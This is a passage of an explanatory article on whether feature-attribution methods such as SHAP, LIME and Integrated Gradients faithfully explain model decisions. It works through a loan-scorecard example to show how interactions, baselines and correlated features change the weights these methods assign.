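# Whether lists of weighted factors can explain a learned model's decisions

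## What does a list of weighted factors say about a decision?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number. For a refused loan, the explanation might give income −10, missed payments −20 and length of credit history −8. For a language model that labels a film review as hostile, the explanation would give every word of the review a number. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the field that studies how people can understand and check models too complicated to read. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics behind these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and count feature attribution among the main ways people see why a complex model gave its answer.

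Lists of weighted factors are older than the models people now use them to explain. Lenders have long used scorecards, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, describes as linear models that assign points to features. A list of weighted factors explains a scorecard's decisions exactly. It is harder to say whether such a list explains anything about other kinds of model, and a small example shows why.

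### A scorecard that adds

Suppose a lender starts everyone at 20 points. Each thousand dollars of yearly income adds 1 point, each missed payment takes off 10, and each year of credit history adds 2. An applicant needs 60 points to get the loan. One applicant earns $40,000, has missed three payments and has six years of history, so she scores 20 + 40 − 30 + 12 = 42, and the lender turns her down. The average applicant earns $50,000, has missed one payment, has ten years of history and scores 80.

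| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars) | 40 | 50 | +1 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −10 | −20 |
| Credit history (years) | 6 | 10 | +2 | −8 |
| Score | 42 | 80 | | −38 |

Each contribution is the points per unit multiplied by the distance from the average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule for any linear model as β(x − μ), where β is the coefficient, x the applicant's value and μ the average.

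The three contributions add up to the whole gap of 38 points, and each stays the same whatever the other two factors are. Two fewer missed payments are worth 20 points both to someone who earns $40,000 and to someone who earns $140,000. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) attribute the lasting popularity of logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, partly to this property. They explain that because the score is a sum of the variables' effects, a bank can easily break down a refusal for a customer who has a right to an explanation.

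Their own scorecard, which they built from 7,844 records of home-equity credit customers, uses 16 variables and divides the values of each into bands with separate points. The scorecard is additive, which means it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one variable. These terms need not be straight lines, so the effect of a variable can bend or level off.

The scale also matters, because a list can give a factor's exact effect in points while its effect on the probability still depends on the applicant's starting odds. On the scorecard of Bücker and colleagues, 20 points double the odds of a good outcome. That raises the probability from 50% to 67% for an applicant with even odds, but only from 98% to 99% for one with odds of 50 to 1.

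### The same scorecard with a condition

Now suppose the lender changes one rule, so that missed payments count only when income is below $45,000. Our applicant still scores 42. The average applicant, who earns more than that, no longer loses points for the one missed payment and scores 90. The gap is now 48 points. Credit history accounts for 8 points, as before, and the other 40 come from income and missed payments jointly.

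The split of those 40 points between income and missed payments depends on which changes first. If we start from the average applicant and lower the income first, the score drops by 20, with 10 from the income itself and 10 from the one missed payment, which now begins to count. Adding two more missed payments then lowers the score by another 20. If we add the two missed payments first, the score doesn't change because the income is still high, and lowering the income then takes off all 40 points. A common solution is to average over the orders, which is the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. It gives −30 for income and −10 for missed payments.

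The list −30, −10, −8 correctly adds up to −48, but it can mispredict how the score would change if the applicant's circumstances were different. If she had missed one payment instead of three, her score would be 62 and she would get the loan. Anyone who relied on the −10 in the list would expect 52 points and another refusal. If she earned $50,000, she would gain 40 points, not the 30 in the list. No line in the list can express the rule that a missed payment lowers the score by ten points only when income is below a certain level.

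The list leaves out an interaction. *Function Trees* (2024), a paper on making interactions visible, defines two variables as interacting if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. The condition on income is about as simple as an interaction can be. Lenders' newer models can contain many more interactions, because gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, allow the effect of heavy borrowing to vary with payment history, the age of the file and other variables.

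### Lists for models that contain none

A neural network is also a function that takes in numbers and produces a number, using a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a nonlinear function (for instance, one that turns every negative value into zero) and passes on the result. Nobody writes the rules by hand. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The nonlinear function makes conditions possible, since a unit can stay at zero until income falls far enough and only then respond to missed payments. Income has its own parameters in the first layer, often many of them, but its effect on the output depends on how later layers combine it with the other inputs, so the network contains no single entry such as "income, −10".

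Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to mix information from different tokens. After a few layers, the numbers that represent "bad" in "not bad" already reflect the "not".

Somebody therefore has to compute the list afterwards. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation, which, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) glosses the term, means one that comes after training. It is also a local explanation, because it concerns one decision, whereas a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. A feature, or factor, is any part of the input that can receive a number: an income, a word, a sentence, a pixel. The number is the feature's weight. (Engineers also call a network's parameters "weights", which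 is a different thing.)

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the usual definition. For a model f and an input x with M features, the weights φ₁ to φ_M satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is the output for some reference case, the baseline. A list that meets this equation is complete. They call such attributions additive, and the word can mislead, because here it describes the list and says nothing about the model. It is possible to find numbers that satisfy the equation for any function at all, as −30, −10 and −8 did for the scorecard with the condition.

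The baseline deserves more attention than it usually gets, because changing it can change the weights. Sarpong and Commey mention an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample of real cases and, for pictures, a blurred copy. In the scorecard with the condition, the baseline could be, instead of the average applicant, somebody who earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has ten years of history. That person scores 70, and our applicant's weights become 0 for income, −20 for missed payments and −8 for history. Income goes from the largest weight to zero, although the applicant and the lender's rules are the same.

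Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) report a similar reversal in simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to her shortfall when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When she was compared with those who had passed with delinquency histories closer to hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, her use of revolving credit contributed most.

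### Additivity and independence

People often object to these lists by saying that "the features are not independent". This can mean either that the model does not simply add effects or that the features are related in the data, as when people with low incomes also tend to miss more payments. Additivity is a property of the model and statistical independence is a property of the data, and either can hold without the other. The original scorecard remains a sum even in a town where every low earner misses payments. The scorecard with the condition contains an interaction even if income and missed payments are unrelated.

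In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a "linearity assumption" behind word-by-word explanations, under which the contributions of different parts of the input are "independent from each other". The word "independent" can be misleading here. It refers to additivity, meaning that the contributions can be added together, whether or not the words predict one another in ordinary text.

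Relations in the data also affect the weights through the way a method handles absent features. Many methods measure a feature's contribution by treating it as absent and substituting other values for it. Chen and colleagues studied the effect of this choice in the additive model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, for an input where all three features equal 1 and their averages are 0. If the method chooses the substitute values without regard to the known features, the weights are 1, 2 and 3, however the features are correlated. If it uses values that tend to accompany the known ones, correlated features share credit. When only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives weights of 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

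Merrick and Taly give a starker example, a toy rule for hiring furniture movers that recommends every man and nobody else. In their invented data, all the good lifters are men. SHAP is a popular family of tools based on the Shapley value. For a man who lifts well, its original definition assigns 0.05 each to being male and to lifting, although the rule does not use lifting.

That looks like an error, but not everyone agrees. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn of the opposite mistake. They argue that a method that treats related features as independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model, but they are judging explanations by the definition that accounts for correlations. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of definition depends on the purpose, and they prefer the one that ignores correlations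 when a refused borrower wants to know about the bank's model. This seems right for this applicant and this model.

Independent features would settle that dispute but would not remove the interaction. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find the Shapley value of limited use for non-additive models even when features are independent.

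### Three ways to read a weight

A reader may take the entry "missed payments, −10" to mean that the list assigns ten of the 48 points between this applicant and the baseline to missed payments. Every complete list divides the whole difference among its factors in this way, and anyone can check this by adding up the entries.

A reader may also take it to mean that the score would be ten points higher with an average number of missed payments. The corresponding claim was true for the original scorecard, where the weight was −20. With the condition in place, the ten-point claim is false because the score would be 20 points higher.

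Such failures can also occur without interactions. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the weight of x is +2. Although the weight is positive, increasing x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum. Moving x back to its average would lower the score by one point rather than two, because the weight is measured from the average output, 0, and the output for a person with average x is f(0) = 1.

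Finally, a reader may take the entry as a claim about computation, that the model reached its answer by subtracting ten points for missed payments. Correct predictions are not enough to establish this. Suppose the lender replaces the original scorecard's program with a table that stores the finished score for every combination of income, missed payments and history. The scores stay the same, so the list still divides the gap correctly and still predicts the effect of returning factors to their averages. But the program now looks up each score instead of adding points.

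Many researchers want a method to give the same weights to any two models whose outputs always agree, a property that Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance. This is sensible when the question is how the output depends on the input. But a method with this property cannot distinguish the adding program from the table, so evidence for a claim about how a model computes its output has to come from inside the model.

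### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the usual word for how well an explanation matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, in contrast to plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their definition is closest to the claim about computation, but many of the tests they review concern change. In these tests, researchers erase the words with the largest weights and see whether the decision flips. A list can do well on such a test and still misdescribe the computation, as the lender's table shows.

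A list of sensible factors is plausible, so it is easy to mistake for a faithful account of how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decides. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. They conclude that human opinions about an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since judging that requires knowing how the model works, and people who already knew would not need the explanation.

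They would rather have researchers establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to be useful. They do not ask for perfect faithfulness, because an explanation loses information by simplifying, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that verdicts on faithfulness can vary between tasks and models.

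## How are the weights computed, and why do the methods disagree?

A single output does not show which features it depends on. Attribution methods therefore run the model on other inputs, or measure how steeply its output changes as the input changes, and condense the results into one number per feature. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: what the absence of a feature means (the value function), which reference case is the baseline, what path leads from the baseline to the input, which altered copies of the input count as near it (the perturbation distribution), and what quantity the method passes back through the network's layers (the conservation rule). Most methods involve only some of these choices.

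The scorecard that counts missed payments only when income is below $45,000 is a useful test case because we know its rule. Our applicant (income of $40,000, three missed payments, six years of history) scores 42, and the average applicant (income of $50,000, one missed payment, ten years of history) scores 90.

### The plain gradient

The simplest method takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

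φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

The gradient method changes one feature by a tiny amount, holds the others at their actual values and compares the result with the original output, so it needs no baseline. For our applicant, the slopes are +1 per thousand dollars, −10 per missed payment and +2 per year of history.

These slopes are rates, so they depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in dollars, the first slope would be 0.001. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which in effect compares that value with zero. If we multiply by the distance from the average applicant instead, we get −10, −20 and −8, the same list as for the original scorecard, which had no condition. These weights add up to −38, although the gap is now −48, because the income threshold is too far away to affect the slope at $40,000.

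The slope can also miss a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no weight, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the slopes over many copies of the input with random noise added. This helps only if the noise is large enough to move some copies to where the function is not flat.

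### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that works on any model, because it needs only the outputs. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a linear surrogate g that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, by minimising

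Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros for parts present and absent. D is the distance between the copy and the original. The function π makes closer copies count for more, and the width σ sets how quickly a copy's importance falls with distance. The term Ω keeps the list short, for instance by allowing at most ten words. The coefficients of g are the weights.

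Suppose we apply this to the scorecard and "remove" a feature by giving it the average applicant's value, so that there are eight possible copies. If the width σ is very small, only the copies with a single replacement matter, and the weights are −40, −20 and −8. These are the results of replacing one feature at a time, a method known as occlusion, and they add up to −68. If σ is so large that all eight copies count equally, the weights for the same scorecard are −30, −10 and −8, but the surrogate starts from 95 instead of 90 and gives our applicant 47 points instead of 42.

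Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the colour covers the whole picture. And if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies and showing users the result.

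### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value also switches features on and off, but it fixes in advance how much each combination counts. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The weight of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and M is the number of features overall. For missed payments in the scorecard, the sets S are the empty set, income alone, history alone, and both, and the formula gives them the shares 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Replacing one missed payment with three changes the score by 0, −20, 0 and −20 respectively. The weighted sum is −20/6 − 20/3 = −10, the figure that averaging over the orders gave before.

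With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software has to estimate the sum or use shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if we drop Ω and replace π with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where k is the number of features present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. This version is KernelSHAP. The formula is infinite when no feature or every feature is present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. For the scorecard, the surrogate has to start at 90 and end at 42, and the six copies in between count equally. TreeSHAP, a faster version for models made of decision trees, exploits the structure of the trees, as *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on comparing explanations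 visually, describes.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the problem of flat regions by adding up slopes along the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all features move together, each in proportion to its distance. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope of one half times the distance of 2 gives a weight of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

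Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values using the function min(x₁, x₂), which could represent the number of bicycles a workshop can build from x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels. With one frame, three pairs of wheels and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the frame all the credit for the one bicycle, because frames are the scarcer part at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each part half the credit, because neither makes a bicycle without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

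The scorecard shows the same difference. Integrated Gradients needs a function without jumps, so suppose the lender phases in the condition over a few dollars around $45,000. The path from the average applicant crosses this threshold halfway, and the weights are about −30, −10 and −8, the same as the Shapley values. If the lender moves the threshold to $42,000, the path crosses it later, when missed payments have risen to 2.6, and the weights become about −36, −4 and −8. The Shapley values do not change, because they depend only on the scores for the eight combinations of the two people's features.

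The weights depend on the baseline, as they do in the other methods. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets a weight of zero, even if the model depends on it being black.

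Image heatmaps usually show such a list, with each pixel coloured by its weight. Some come from a different family of methods, which includes layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. These methods pass the output back one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of the layer below by a fixed rule, until it reaches the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these two methods lack implementation invariance, and Lundberg and Lee call DeepLIFT's rules heuristic.

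### What the axioms settle

Nobody can look up the right weights for a complicated model, so many researchers judge a method by the general conditions, or axioms, it meets.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The weights add up to the difference from the baseline output | Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g) |
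| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | f does not depend on xᵢ ⇒ φᵢ = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal weights | f unchanged by swapping i and j, xᵢ = xⱼ, x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ ⇒ φᵢ = φⱼ |

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once we decide what it means for a feature to be absent, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other conditions. The first is that missing features get zero weight. The second, consistency, is that a feature's weight does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for Integrated Gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* with four new sets of axioms. One set keeps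 completeness, linearity and dummy but replaces symmetry with a stronger condition.

These theorems are less decisive than the word "unique" suggests, because with a single baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all four axioms in the table but give different weights in the bicycle example.

### When one feature copies another

The Shapley formula doesn't specify v(S), and when features are related, the weights depend heavily on how it is chosen. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model outputs its first feature, x₁. The second feature, x₂, always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain why the output for the input (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 0.5.

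The two ways to replace a missing feature are the marginal (or interventional) method, which ignores the known feature, and the conditional (or observational) method, which takes it into account.

| Features known | Average output, missing feature replaced independently | Average output, given the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

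With independent replacement, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second and x₂ adds nothing, so the weights are 0.5 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a weight of 0.25.

The weights 0.5 and 0 measure how the program's output depends on what we feed into each input. The weights 0.25 and 0.25 instead measure how much learning each feature's value changes our expectation of the output. Someone who learns only that x₂ = 1 can predict the output perfectly.

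The conditional weights seem to break the dummy axiom, since x₂ has no effect on the model. Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley values satisfy the axiom for the function v, which does depend on x₂ in the conditional version. But a user wants the axiom to hold for the model. The conditional version also gives the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 the same weights, because their outputs agree on every input that ever occurs. Independent replacement gives the three models different weights, but it has to run them on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Nothing in training constrains what a learned model outputs for such inputs.

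Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version, then used independent replacement as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition and that attempts to "improve" it are a mistake. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data. However, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and does not pursue the alternative.

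Neither version shows what would happen if a change in one feature caused a change in another, as when a higher income helps someone pay on time. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that counts such indirect effects, but the user has to supply the causal relations between the features.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that independent replacement is equivalent to computing a separate list against each person in the reference data and averaging the lists. Using the average person as a single baseline gives the same result for a linear model, but not for the scorecard with the condition. Suppose the reference data consist of two people who earn $40,000 and $60,000, each with one missed payment and ten years of history. The averaged list is −20, −15 and −8, while the list computed against their average, a person who earns $50,000,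 is −30, −10 and −8.

A baseline of zeros can be worse than either, because zero often has no particular meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that with a baseline of averages, the weights do not depend on which gender is coded as 0, and a person of average height and body weight gets a weight of zero for both features.

### One family of local approximations

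Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as a simple function that imitates the model near one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that the same description fits eight popular methods, including all four described above. Each method finds the linear function g that minimises the average error

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

over random changes ξ to the input x₀. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the distribution of the changes, and in the error ℓ. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion compare outputs, and the gradient methods compare slopes. The weights in this table are for our applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline where the method needs one.

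| Method | Where the simple function has to fit | Income | Missed payments | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny changes around the input | +1 | −10 | +2 |
| Gradient × distance from baseline | A tiny step towards the baseline | −10 | −20 | −8 |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole line from baseline to input | −30 | −10 | −8 |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature replaced | −40 | −20 | −8 |
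| LIME, equal importance | All on/off copies | −30 | −10 | −8 |
| KernelSHAP | All on/off copies, exact at both ends | −30 | −10 | −8 |

Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, a common source of image heatmaps, do not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear function matches the model everywhere, then for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the best linear function's worst error over all inputs. They prove this by taking the input where the explanation fits worst and stretching the neighbourhood to include it. Asking for the best explanation therefore makes sense only once someone has named the neighbourhood the user cares about, and an explanation may still fit well there.

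Their experiments also show that a benchmark that alters inputs in one way favours the methods that alter them in the same way. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set these features to zero, the output changed least for LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. When they added random noise instead, it changed least for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

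The methods give different weights even for a linear model. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients wᵢ, while the others return wᵢxᵢ when the baseline is zero. Both results are correct but are in different units. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that such guarantees of correctness cover only simple functions (linear ones for LIME, additive ones for SHAP), whereas people most need explanations for complicated ones.

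### How often the methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable between methods.

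The team turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common. Rank agreement also requires the same position, sign agreement the same sign, and signed rank agreement both. The remaining two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of a chosen set of features. None of the six takes the size of the weights into account. The occlusion list for our applicant (−40, −20, −8) agrees perfectly with the Shapley list (−30, −10, −8) on every measure, although only the occlusion list correctly implies that she would get the loan with two fewer missed payments.

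"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets: criminal defendants (COMPAS, 7 features), German loan applicants (20 features), news sentences and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one list tended to reverse the other's order. Disagreement was generally stronger for the German data, and stronger still for text, where the share of top words that both methods ranked in the same position was below 0.1 for most pairs. The text model was an LSTM, a design older than the transformer. For photographs, agreement depended on the unit being weighted: the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which weighted whole patches, and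 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which weighted single pixels.

On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues found the same division, between wᵢ and wᵢxᵢ, even for linear models. So part of the measured conflict comes from comparing rates with contributions. For example, the slope for our applicant's income is positive because more income would help her, while its Shapley value is negative because she earns less than average. A measure based on signs counts this as a disagreement, even though the two are compatible.

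In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of respondents used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements in their own work, but this is 12 of the 14 participants who reported such disagreements. The other two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

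Later studies extend these findings. *XALIGN* reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME show similar patterns for several features of the German data, including loan duration and amount, but do not always agree on direction or size. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanations of the same type to how they replace missing features and handle interactions, and gives an example in which related features alone produce disagreement.

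Even a seemingly harmless choice about how to represent a feature can change the weights. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations for models given age as an exact number or in bands. The switch changed KernelSHAP's weight for age by more than its sampling noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in some conditions up to 94% of cases had a large change in a SHAP weight with no change of class. Simply running LIME again changed its ranking of the features more than the bands did.

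*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This makes the choice of method matter less, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME with equal importance all give our applicant the same list, which leaves out the rule about income.

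## What happens to a joint effect when it is split into separate weights?

The list −30, −10 and −8 includes the points our applicant loses because of the lender's condition, but not the condition itself. The methods that produce the list divide those points between income and missed payments. We can see exactly how they are divided by writing the score as a sum with terms for joint effects.

### A sum with room for joint effects

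As before, v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. However complicated the model is, this function equals

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ m(T),

where the sum runs over every non-empty set T of features inside S. For a single feature, m is its separate effect, v({1}) − v(∅). For two features, m is what their separate effects leave unexplained:

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

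For a larger set, m is likewise whatever the smaller sets inside it do not account for. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 of these terms, and a function is additive if all but the n single-feature terms are zero.

In the scorecard with the condition, the separate effects are −20 for income, 0 for missed payments and −8 for credit history. Income and missed payments together take off 40 points, 20 more than their separate effects add up to, so their joint effect is −20. All other joint effects are zero.

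The Shapley value turns these terms into weights by a simple rule:

φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, over every set T that contains i.

This follows from averaging over the orders. A joint effect enters the output when the last member of its set is added, and that member gets all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the members get equal shares on average. Income therefore gets −20 − 10 = −30, and missed payments get 0 − 10 = −10.

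The entry of −10 for missed payments is therefore half of a joint effect. It equals what the lender deducts for one missed payment only because our applicant has two more missed payments than the average applicant, and half of that difference is one.

The joint effect also depends on the baseline. It disappears if we compare our applicant with someone who earns the same $40,000, because income then doesn't differ between them.

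### Why the shares are equal

The equal split follows from the axioms and does not depend on how the model combines the features. Linearity lets us treat each term separately, and the dummy axiom means features outside the set get no share. The features in the set are interchangeable because the term appears only when all of them are present, so symmetry and completeness require equal shares.

Kumar and colleagues use a model that multiplies its features together to show how uninformative it can be to split a joint effect into separate weights. If the features are independent and each averages zero, every feature gets the same weight regardless of its own value. That weight is f(x)/d, the model's output divided by the number of features. For example, if three features have the values 10, 2 and 0.5, the output is 10 and each feature gets a weight of 3.33.

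Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient. Without it, a rule could give nothing to features that have no effect and divide the total equally among the rest. Applied to the original scorecard, this rule would give each of the three factors −12.67, which would not help anyone understand how the scorecard works. They argue that, for someone interested in the effect of changing a feature, Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as this rule is about linear ones. That is true of the product, whose whole output is one joint effect, but it seems too strong for a model made up mostly of separate effects, because the Shapley value assigns each of those in full to its own feature.

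Splitting the credit equally also makes the weights depend on how we divide the input. Suppose a classifier responds only when a text contains both "New York" and "hotel". If "New York" is one feature, it gets half the credit. If "New" and "York" are separate tokens, each gets a third, so "New York" gets two thirds in total.

Kumar and colleagues find a related problem with copied features in the conditional version of the Shapley value, which accounts for relations in the data. We can illustrate it with a model that outputs 1 when A and B are both 1, where each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. For the input (1, 1), A and B each get a weight of 0.375. If we add C, an exact copy of B, A's weight rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, together less than B had alone. As Kumar and colleagues point out, if B is a sensitive feature and C is not, two fairness audits of effectively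 the same function could report different numbers.

### Three different rules with the same weights

Splitting can hide a rule with as few as two factors, each present (1) or absent (0). Suppose the factors are a guarantor and collateral for a loan, and we explain the output at (1, 1) relative to the baseline (0, 0). One lender approves only applicants who have both (AND), another approves anyone who has at least one (OR), and a third gives half a point for each (the average). A fourth function, exclusive-or, outputs 1 when exactly one factor is present.

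| Function | Formula | Output with neither, one, both | Each separate effect | Joint effect | Weights | Change if we remove one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −2 | 0, 0 | +1 |

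With two features, a feature's Shapley value is halfway between its effect alone and its effect when the other is already present. These effects are 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the average of the two features, so the Shapley value is 0.5 in all three cases. For exclusive-or, the effects are +1 and −1, so the Shapley value is 0.

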